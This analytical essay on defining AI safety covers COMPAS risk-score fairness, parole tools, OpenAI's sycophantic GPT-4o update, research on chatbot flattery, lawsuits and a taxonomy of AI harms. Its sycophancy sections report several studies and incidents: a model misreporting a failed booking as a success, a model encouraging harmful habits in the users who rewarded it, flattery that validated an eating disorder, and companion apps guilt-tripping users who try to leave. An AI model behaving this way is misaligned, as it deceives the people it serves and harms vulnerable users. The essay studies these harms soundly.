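In both groups, a flag is right 60% of the time, and the score flags 60% of the people who reoffend. But among people who don't reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the other group.

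The developer could lower group A's false positive rate to 17%, but only by changing how many reoffenders the score misses or how often its flags are correct. If 60% of the people flagged must still reoffend, the score would miss about 74% of the people in group A who reoffend, up from 40%. If it must still miss only 40% of them, about 78% of the people flagged in group A would reoffend, so a flag would mean a higher risk for group A than for the other group. Chouldechova found much the same in the Broward data, where the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Matching the false positive rates while holding predictive value fixed would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders.

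The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the score never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is then zero in every group. COMPAS was far from perfect. ProPublica found that, given two defendants, one more likely to reoffend than the other, it ranked them correctly only 63.6% of the time.

### Which standard it failed

COMPAS operated correctly, or nearly so, by the standard of predictive value, but it failed by the standard of equal error rates. Both verdicts are based on the same people and the same scores, and inspecting the program would not reveal a broken component that settled the matter. When base rates differ between groups, every imperfect score fails at least one of these tests. So anyone who classes bias as a "failure", as some studies of AI incidents do, has already chosen a standard, whether or not they say so.

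This is awkward for a definition of AI safety that requires a failure. Under that definition, any harm to the 805 Black and 349 white defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flagged would count as a safety problem if people in the field preferred equal error rates, but not if they preferred predictive value, although nothing about the defendants would be different. The wide definition includes any harm they suffered in either case, but people still have to decide how many wrong flags are acceptable and how to distribute them between groups. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

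The specification doesn't settle whether the unequal errors count as a failure, because the stated target, a new offence within two years, leaves open how errors should be distributed between groups. Northpointe cited a rule of thumb that a satisfactory score ranks pairs of defendants correctly at least 70% of the time. In its own study, the figure was 68%. COMPAS therefore fell slightly short of that benchmark for everybody, which got far less attention than the racial gap.

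Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record only whom the police arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people counted as false positives may well have reoffended without being caught. If police also catch one group more readily than the other, a score can predict arrests correctly and still be wrong about crime, which would be called a functional insufficiency in the terms used for cars.

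Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reject the premise that the true base rates differ, because they see no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. If they are right, the identity would allow a score to meet both standards, at least for actual crimes. But nobody could check whether it did, since, as they concede, reliable data exist only on arrests.

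They also find that race causes higher COMPAS scores, and that models of this type make the bias in the data worse. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tried to reconstruct part of the secret formula and reported that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. These findings seem opposed, but both could be true if race affects who gets arrested and arrests then raise the score. The same paper found that a model using only a defendant's age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, which suggests that the gap can arise without a biased programmer or a complicated program.

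Some developers now write a fairness standard into training. Labrecque (2025) presented a method that adds a penalty for racial differences to the score the model is trained to improve, instead of checking for those differences afterwards. As with the penalties for the bedside camera, somebody has to choose how large the penalty should be. Once they have, outsiders at least have a stated standard to judge the model against.

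### Justice or safety?

Someone could accept all this and still say that unequal errors are a matter of justice, which anti-discrimination law already deals with, and that calling them a safety problem only causes confusion.

This point has some merit, because the gap between groups measures how harm is distributed, and a county can close it while doing more harm. Suppose Broward County had used a lower cut-off for white defendants, so that their false positive rate also reached 45%. The gap would have disappeared, but the county would have wrongly flagged about 320 more white defendants. It would also have correctly flagged more white reoffenders, but few people would say the change made the score safer for the people it rates.

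But the errors behind the gap do harm individual people. Chouldechova shows that if courts give a harsher penalty to everyone with a high-risk score, the average difference in penalty between the groups, among people who would not reoffend, equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk score meant 30 more days in jail, then at the Broward rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend an average of about six more days in jail than white defendants who would not reoffend. False negatives can also harm people, such as when a court releases someone who then attacks a stranger.

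The attack counts as harm even under the narrow, mostly physical definition in the 1990 safety guide, but thirty days in a cell may not. Under that definition, the score could be a safety matter for the public but not for the defendants, and it is hard to see a good reason to exclude them. Officials describe such tools in the language of safety. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that every decision, informed by risk assessments, "centers on protecting public safety". Critics of equal error rates also argue in terms of safety. In a passage that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote, Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that meeting common definitions of fairness means giving up "some degree of public safety". Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute that claim because it treats predictions of arrest as the measure of accuracy.

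So the reply is a good argument against calling the disparity a safety problem, at least for people who exclude systemic harm from safety, but not against counting the wrongful detentions as safety problems.

### COMPAS and similar tools since then

COMPAS stayed in use after the dispute. Severson reports that hundreds of jurisdictions use it for decisions before trial, at sentencing and in custody. In its report for the 2025 fiscal year, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections describes using it from intake onwards to assess the risk of reoffending and to plan programmes and supervision.

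In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, the jail uses COMPAS to assign people to custody levels within 72 hours of admission. The outcome that matters for this use is misconduct inside the jail, while most earlier validation studies had tested how well COMPAS predicted reoffending after release. Staff can override the recommendation and did so in about 4.8% of cases. Severson's stated plan was to compare the results by age and sex, and it does not mention race.

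Other places, including McLean County, Illinois, use a similar tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) stresses that the judge always decides whether to release or detain someone.

Louisiana, by contrast, passed a law in 2024 that denies parole hearings to prisoners with a moderate or high score on TIGER, a tool used by its prison system. State officials and university researchers built TIGER about a decade ago to work out which prisoners needed counselling, therapy or job training. ProPublica and Verite News reported in 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high scores, although not all of them would otherwise have been eligible. The parole board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the scores between August and mid-December 2024. One was for Calvin Alexander, a nearly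 blind 70-year-old in a wheelchair with a clean disciplinary record. TIGER mostly measures facts about a prisoner's past, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, so prisoners cannot improve their scores by behaving well.

Before the law took effect, the board could disagree with the score. In 2021 it heard Alonzo Allen's case. He had the same rating as Alexander and a similar criminal history, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was driving trucks and had not violated his parole.

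Paroles fell from 858 in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office to 185 in his first two years, ProPublica later reported. The score is only part of the reason. The same law requires a unanimous vote and three years of clean conduct, and the board's director also cites a changed prison population. Supporters say the law protects the public. According to state figures, 22.2% of people released on parole returned to prison within five years, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full sentence. But the board chose whom to parole, so the gap doesn't prove that parole lowers the risk.

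Louisiana's use of TIGER matters for a definition of AI safety because the system could do much more harm without any change to its software. It could predict reoffending exactly as well as before, but legislators had changed the consequences of a score. Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, said its whole purpose was to slow "the revolving door" by helping prisoners. *Integration harm*, unintended harm from putting a working system into a setting it does not suit, describes only part of what happened, because the law was intended to keep more people in prison.

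Michigan planned to start a pilot in several men's prisons in December 2026, using software from the nonprofit Recidiviz to sort prisoners into five security levels. Staff committees used to make this decision. The corrections department expects the software to predict violence about 30% better, according to iXBT's *Мичиган запускает ИИ-алгоритм для сортировки заключённых по уровню опасности* (2026), but has not disclosed the data behind that figure. Without the data, outsiders cannot calculate the software's predictive value or its error rates for any group.

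## Chatbots tuned to please their users

OpenAI invites people to rate ChatGPT's answers, and in April 2025 those ratings probably helped make the chatbot worse for them. The company updated GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Nothing in the software had broken. Most of the tests before release had gone well, and the people who tried the new version in advance had liked it.

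### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the episode on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives more detail about the training.

OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

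The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. The company called this an early assessment. It did not publish the weight of each signal or a test with one change removed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from the ratings.

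Before release, OpenAI ran the new model through a broad set of automatic tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who had the new version with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later described as "the wrong call".

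OpenAI had safety tests that could stop a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release process had no test for sycophancy.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about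 a day.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, as it already did with other safety risks. Its earlier, narrower idea of a safety risk had mattered in practice, because sycophancy involved no malicious user and the tests that could have stopped the update were mostly designed to detect other problems.

### How approval turns into flattery

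Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model pursuing human approval, partly by exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how this can happen under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) without anyone asking for it.

The process starts with people comparing pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and gives each one a score. In the commonly used Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

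P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of the time raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the belief. The agreeing answer then scores about 0.41 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40.

Next, developers train the chatbot to earn high scores without drifting too far from how it behaved before. In the idealised solution that Shapira and colleagues study, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the training pushes. If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, this gives:

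odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(β × score gap)

If the chatbot originally agreed with false beliefs 30% of the time, it would now agree 39% of the time with β = 1, 59% with β = 3 and 76% with β = 5. The raters only mildly preferred agreement, yet the chatbot ends up flattering people more consistently than the raters favoured flattery.

Real scores vary from answer to answer, and a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of the change when training strongly optimises for the scores. A model that almost always gives the right answer, whatever the user believes, produces few agreeing answers for training to amplify. If raters had preferred corrections in this example, the same training would have reduced sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation amplifies a bias in the scores but does not create one. In their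 experiments such biases were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered. They also derive a remedy that subtracts just enough from the score of agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before training.

The extra training signal in the GPT-4o update came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, not from paid raters comparing answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had tested something similar in simulation six months earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on such ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

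In another setting, simulated users asked a chatbot therapist for support with harmful habits, and some rewarded it for encouraging the habit. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encouraged them, while giving almost everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no increase. Simulated users may be cruder than real ones, and the model was small even by the standards of the time, so the experiment shows that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does. It also suggests why the average result of an A/B test could look fine while a few people got dangerous answers.

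### A failure, or exactly what the training rewarded?

The GPT-4o update, like the hospital's bedside camera, counts as a failure or a success depending on what people take its purpose to be.

The model failed by the standard of OpenAI's written specification, the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. It also fell short of what OpenAI intended, since the company wanted a better assistant and withdrew this one. But it probably operated correctly when judged by its training objective. OpenAI chose the reward signals and their weights, and the model moved towards answers that scored well on the combination. Shapira and colleagues draw a similar line. They call it a specification failure when developers reward a model for passing a correctness check that favours wrong answers. They treat a reward learned from people's preferences differently, because a bias in it reflects what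 people actually chose.

Users' expectations don't settle the matter either. The nurses in the camera case were plainly disappointed, but here the people in the A/B test approved of the new model, while others complained as soon as they had it. Someone who asks for honest advice and gets flattery may be unable to tell, and may click thumbs-up.

People who limit AI safety to malfunctions could still include the April update by pointing to the Model Spec, but they would have more trouble including the milder sycophancy that companies leave in their products. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from seven developers and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. It also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from posters the forum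 had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases. The GPT-4o version tested dates from November 2024, months before the April update, and nobody withdrew it for being sycophantic. If its developer was satisfied with it, its sycophancy is hard to call a malfunction, but the people it misleads are harmed just the same.

### What experiments have measured

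Since 2025, researchers have run several large randomised experiments on whether this kind of flattery does harm. Their findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the researchers compared sycophantic chatbots with different things.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. In the experiments with invented conflicts, participants wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a sycophantic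 answer, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

Those are substantial effects for one conversation, but part of them may come from criticism by the comparison chatbot. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the other chatbot in the live conversations was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared a flattering chatbot with a harshly critical one. In the published version, the researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline and explain that participants often took neutral answers for agreement. They also measured intentions and messages, but did not check whether anyone's relationship suffered.

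*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral chatbot. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or used no chatbot for the study. The researchers ran the neutral version's answers through the model a second time to remove validating language. They chose topics where uncritical agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

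Participants normally preferred advice from friends and family to advice from the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 points against 5.70. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in time spent with other people, feeling understood by them, or intellectual humility. Satisfaction was measured weekly, but the group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, so it isn't clear whether the sycophantic chatbot left people less satisfied than no chatbot would have.

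In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions about matters such as investing, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or didn't before making their choice. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet talking to it moved people's choices closer to those of people who had leaned the other way, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart.

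The likely explanation is that even a biased adviser tells people things they had not thought of. When the researchers made the chatbot much more sycophantic, the moderating effect shrank, and people's choices were about as far apart as they were without a chatbot. Flattery did push people towards their first opinions, but the information in ordinary answers outweighed it. Someone choosing between two funds also wants the better return, whereas someone describing a quarrel with a friend may mostly want to hear that they were right. This difference could explain why participants in this study did not prefer extra sycophancy, while 55% of those in another of the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the sycophantic chatbot over a neutral and a challenging one.

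Companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or partners, can please users not only with flattery but also by displaying warmth and claiming to have feelings. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of this behaviour in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", in five steps from cold and formal to very warm.

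The warm versions were initially 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but this advantage had fallen to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. People using the warm versions nevertheless became more attached. They reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers take as a sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and typical models released in 2025 were fairly close to that level.

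Kirk and colleagues found no discernible effect of the warm versions on emotional or social health after a month. People who grow fond of a chatbot without becoming lonelier or more depressed have not obviously been harmed, unless the habit itself counts as harm. A four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, described in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), found no significant effect from the type of chatbot people received, although heavier users were lonelier and more dependent. That link may run in either direction, since lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

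The same review describes an audit of six companion apps. When users said goodbye, five of the apps responded with manipulative messages, such as ones that made users feel guilty for leaving, and these messages kept people in the conversation longer. If a company wrote or selected such messages to keep people from leaving, the app is working as designed. It is also *harm by design* only if keeping people in a conversation they want to leave counts as harm.

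### What the lawsuits allege

None of these trials measured suicide or psychosis, and trials of this size would be unlikely to detect them if they were rare. If a chatbot caused a grave crisis in one user out of 100,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would have about a 2% chance of including even one case. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, and the same rate would mean 9,000 cases among them. The small average effects in the experiments therefore neither confirm nor rule out the much worse harms that families have alleged in court.

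The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, they say that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, then told it about his suicidal thoughts, and that it gave him instructions and encouragement. They call ChatGPT a defective product and accuse OpenAI of failing to warn of known dangers.

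OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It attributed his injuries at least partly to his own "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", noting that its terms forbid asking for advice about suicide. It also said Adam had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people around him had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The conversations are sealed, so outsiders cannot check either account against the full record.

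Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so the update can't explain his death. If the chatbot contributed, it was a version the company had tested, released and seen no reason to withdraw.

Families have continued to sue. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI, filed with partner firms. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes one brought by the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. The family alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom, and that OpenAI designed the product to maximise engagement. The plaintiffs in the other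 two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic.

### Manufacturing defects and design defects

American product liability law offers a way to discuss these cases without deciding whether the chatbot malfunctioned. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack that makes one bottle in a million burst. A *design defect* is a flaw in the design itself, so a product can have one even if it matches its plans exactly. A third ground for liability is failure to warn users of a danger.

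Courts need some other standard for judging a design, and American states use two main tests. Under the *consumer expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the *risk-utility test*, a court weighs the product's danger against its benefits, and mainly considers whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. California, where the Raines sued, has allowed both tests since *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 case about an overturned loader. Under California's risk-utility test, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

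Sycophancy fits the second category better. OpenAI gave everybody the same model, which it had tested and approved. A lawyer could argue that the model departed from the Model Spec and so had something like a manufacturing defect, but there was no correctly made copy to compare it with.

The plaintiffs' position looks fairly strong under the consumer expectations test, because few parents would expect a homework aid to encourage suicide, if that is what happened. OpenAI's misuse defence is more doubtful under this test. Teenagers in distress can be expected to tell a chatbot about it, whatever the terms of service say, and engineers would call this "reasonably foreseeable misuse" at most. However, a foreseeable conversation doesn't prove that the design caused a death, and OpenAI's points about Adam's earlier history are directly relevant to causation.

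The April update had an unusually clear safer alternative, the earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored in about 24 hours. The alternatives to that earlier version are less certain. The neutral chatbot built by Ibrahim and colleagues and the penalty proposed by Shapira and colleagues both suggest that developers can make chatbots agree with users less. A defendant could answer that a less agreeable chatbot might also be less comforting or useful, and nobody has shown that either change would prevent a suicide.

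A federal court in Florida considered some of these issues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after what Thubron describes as an obsession with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company argued that it provided a service rather than a product, and that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

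This line between design and expression is hard to draw for a flattering chatbot, because its flattery consists of words but its tendency to flatter comes from training. Garcia's case will not resolve the question, because Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the app was defective.

Lawyers in the social media addiction trials of 2026 made a similar distinction, attacking features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback rather than the posts and videos that other people had made. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. The jury held the companies responsible for products that had kept people's attention much as intended. The verdict is not strictly a finding of a design defect, because negligence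 concerns whether a company took reasonable care.

### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, resolves one of the arguments in Garcia's case because it classifies software as a product. It applies only to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so on 5 December 2026 claims still fell under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

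A product is defective under the new directive if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires, even if it works as designed. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the product's intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Makers also remain liable for defects they introduce through software updates under their control. This would cover an update like the one to GPT-4o if it caused a recognised injury.

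The directive makes some claims easier to prove than others. If a person shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, the court presumes that the product was defective. Someone harmed by a chatbot that worked as trained could not use that rule. They may instead have to rely on another presumption, which covers cases so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult. They would still have to show that a defect was likely.

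The directive also limits which harms count. These include death, physical injury and "medically recognised" damage to psychological health, so a psychosis could qualify if a claimant proved that a chatbot had caused it. The reluctance to apologise that Cheng and colleagues measured would not qualify, though it might count under Fearnley and colleagues' proposal to treat psychological harm as a safety matter. Under the directive's preamble, information as such is not a product. A company could therefore argue that a chatbot's advice is information, much as Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's words were speech. A claimant would presumably reply that the defect is in the software that produced the advice.

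## What 200 recorded incidents show about how AI causes harm

The car crash, the risk score and the flattering chatbot drew attention partly because they are hard to classify, so they can't show how often AI does harm without failing. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), Mia Hoffmann, a research fellow at CSET, sorted a larger set of recorded incidents by *mechanism*, the way the harm came about.

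Her cases come from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit catalogue of events in which AI or other algorithmic systems caused or nearly caused harm. It opened in November 2020 and had more than 1,200 entries by the time she wrote. Researchers can apply their own classification schemes to the entries. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed two such schemes when the database held just over 750 entries.

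Hoffmann began with more than 200 incidents that CSET had annotated using the framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023). This framework traces a "chain of harm", the series of events between deploying an AI system and the harm itself, and it requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from recurring patterns in these chains. Because CSET had not picked those incidents at random, and the database had since grown by more than half, she then drew a random sample of 200 incidents and sorted them by the same six mechanisms.

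| Mechanism | Intended harm? | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | The developer built the system to do harm | "Nudify" apps that make fake nude pictures of real people |
| Misuse | Yes | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | Forum users imitate celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
| Attack on the system | Yes | Someone breaks into the system or tricks it | Users word their requests so that ChatGPT bypasses its safeguards |
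| AI failure | No | The system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse or produces biased output | An Arkansas program miscalculates care hours for disabled people |
| Failure of human oversight | No | The people supervising the system don't catch or overrule a bad output | Staff accept a voice-matching program's implausible accusations of exam cheating |
| Integration harm | No | A working system has harmful side effects in its setting | Starbucks' scheduling program gives employees unstable hours |

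AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, recorded in 89 of the 200 incidents. Hoffmann recorded no AI failure in the other 111. Given a random sample of this size, failures probably account for between 38% and 51% of incidents in the whole database. A definition of AI safety limited to failures would therefore exclude about half of the recorded incidents, and possibly three-fifths.

In 48 incidents, someone evidently meant to do harm, but Hoffmann couldn't tell whether the developer meant harm too. Someone who finds a fake nude of herself online usually can't know whether it came from a nudify app or from a general image generator that a user misused. The distinction matters for prevention, because a government can ban the app, while the maker of a general image generator can add safeguards. But it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the picture is a safety problem, because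 outsiders often can't tell which kind of tool was used.

### Working systems with harmful side effects

Starbucks used its scheduling program to assign shifts according to how busy it expected each store to be. Employees' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. The program saved the company money, but it made employees' finances less stable and their lives outside work harder to plan. Hoffmann thinks Starbucks failed to consider its staff and doubts it meant to cause them hardship.

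The harm was closely tied to the savings, though. A company that matches staff to customers saves money by not paying people for quiet hours, so irregular hours were part of how the program worked, whatever the managers intended. Better predictions alone would not have helped, and could have made matters worse, because the schedule would have followed every dip in trade. Starbucks could have limited late schedule changes, but it would have paid more in wages.

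ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and alerts the police, harmed 911 callers who had nothing to do with the system. Chicago's police began using it in 2016. According to a 2024 evaluation that Hoffmann cites, it led to about 70 dispatches a day over the next six years, twice as many as before. Officers took longer to set out for 911 calls, arrived later and were less likely to arrest anyone.

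Testing the microphones would not have revealed this problem, because officers responding to an alert are unavailable for other calls whether or not the shooting is real. False alarms would still matter because they waste officers' time, and if there were many, the case would also involve the system failing. But the city could have estimated in advance how much officer time the alerts would take. If each alert occupies two officers for 20 minutes, 70 alerts a day take up about 47 officer-hours. Hoffmann recommends impact assessments of this kind before deployment, in consultation with the people the system will affect.

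Her third example is Amazon's search engine. When auditors searched for popular vaccine terms, it ranked products containing misinformation above products that corrected it. Customers who looked at the misleading products then saw more of them on their home pages. Amazon had built the software to promote popular and relevant products, and it was working as intended.

### Systems built to do harm

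Hoffmann's examples of harm by design range from military targeting software to online shops. People have accused Amazon India and the Korean companies Naver and Coupang of rigging their search results to favour their own products over competitors'. She classes these cases as intentional and Starbucks' scheduling as unintentional. Yet all four companies were presumably trying to make money, and the harm fell on other people. The marketplaces may have broken antitrust law, but that doesn't show they wanted to hurt people any more than Starbucks did.

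Nudify apps are a clearer case of harm from systems working as designed. They overwhelmingly harm women and girls, and fixing an app's bugs makes it more harmful. A definition of AI safety that covered only failures would exclude the harm these apps cause when they work properly.

Hoffmann argues that the response to harm by design should depend on whether society accepts the harm. Governments can ban systems whose harm nobody should have to tolerate. In defence and law enforcement, where people accept some intended harm, she wants clear responsibility for each decision, independent bodies with the power to investigate, and rules that limit the harm to what is necessary.

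### How the coding affects the count

Hoffmann counts biased output as an AI failure. One of her main examples is COMPAS, which worked more or less correctly when judged by its predictive value. The 89 failures she counts therefore include both breakdowns and systems that did what their developers specified but treated some groups worse than others. A stricter definition of failure would lower the count.

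She also has to judge intentions that companies rarely disclose. When it is unclear whether a case is harm by design or integration harm, she assumes that nobody intended the harm unless there is evidence that somebody did. This is a reasonable rule for one researcher working from public records, but it means that all the doubtful cases count as integration harm. She acknowledges that intention is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness between intended and unintended harm.

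The database relies on journalists, who prefer striking stories. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of how people respond to AI incidents, warns that sampling bias heavily affects its database's statistics. Hoffmann suspects that the press underreports integration harm compared with misuse. Neither kind of harm requires a failure, so it is hard to say whether this makes the overall share of failures look too high or too low.

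The database misses harm that builds up slowly, because such harm doesn't happen in separate incidents. Hoffmann mentions AI's energy use, students who rely on AI too much, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, an effect that would never appear in the database. Leaving out such harms and counting bias as failure both make failure look more common, so the true share of harm from working systems may well be higher than in her sample.

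Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, since many incidents involve simple systems built for one task. This is a reason not to regulate only the most powerful models. But the database doesn't record how many people use each system, so it can't show whether simple or more capable systems are more dangerous per use. It also can't include disasters that haven't happened yet. CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* says the pattern may change as companies and governments adopt general-purpose models more widely.

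### Products that simply don't work

People who accept the wide definition can focus so much on harm from working systems that they forget to check whether a system works. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argued that scholars, journalists and policymakers were making this mistake. In Michigan, a program called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

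Raji and colleagues borrow the technology scholar Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's sales claims in order to warn about them. For example, critics feared that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica could manipulate voters with personality profiles, but its product was "barely better than chance" at assigning the right scores. Similarly, a debate over whether police should be allowed to use software to read suspects' emotions from their faces can leave people believing that the software works.

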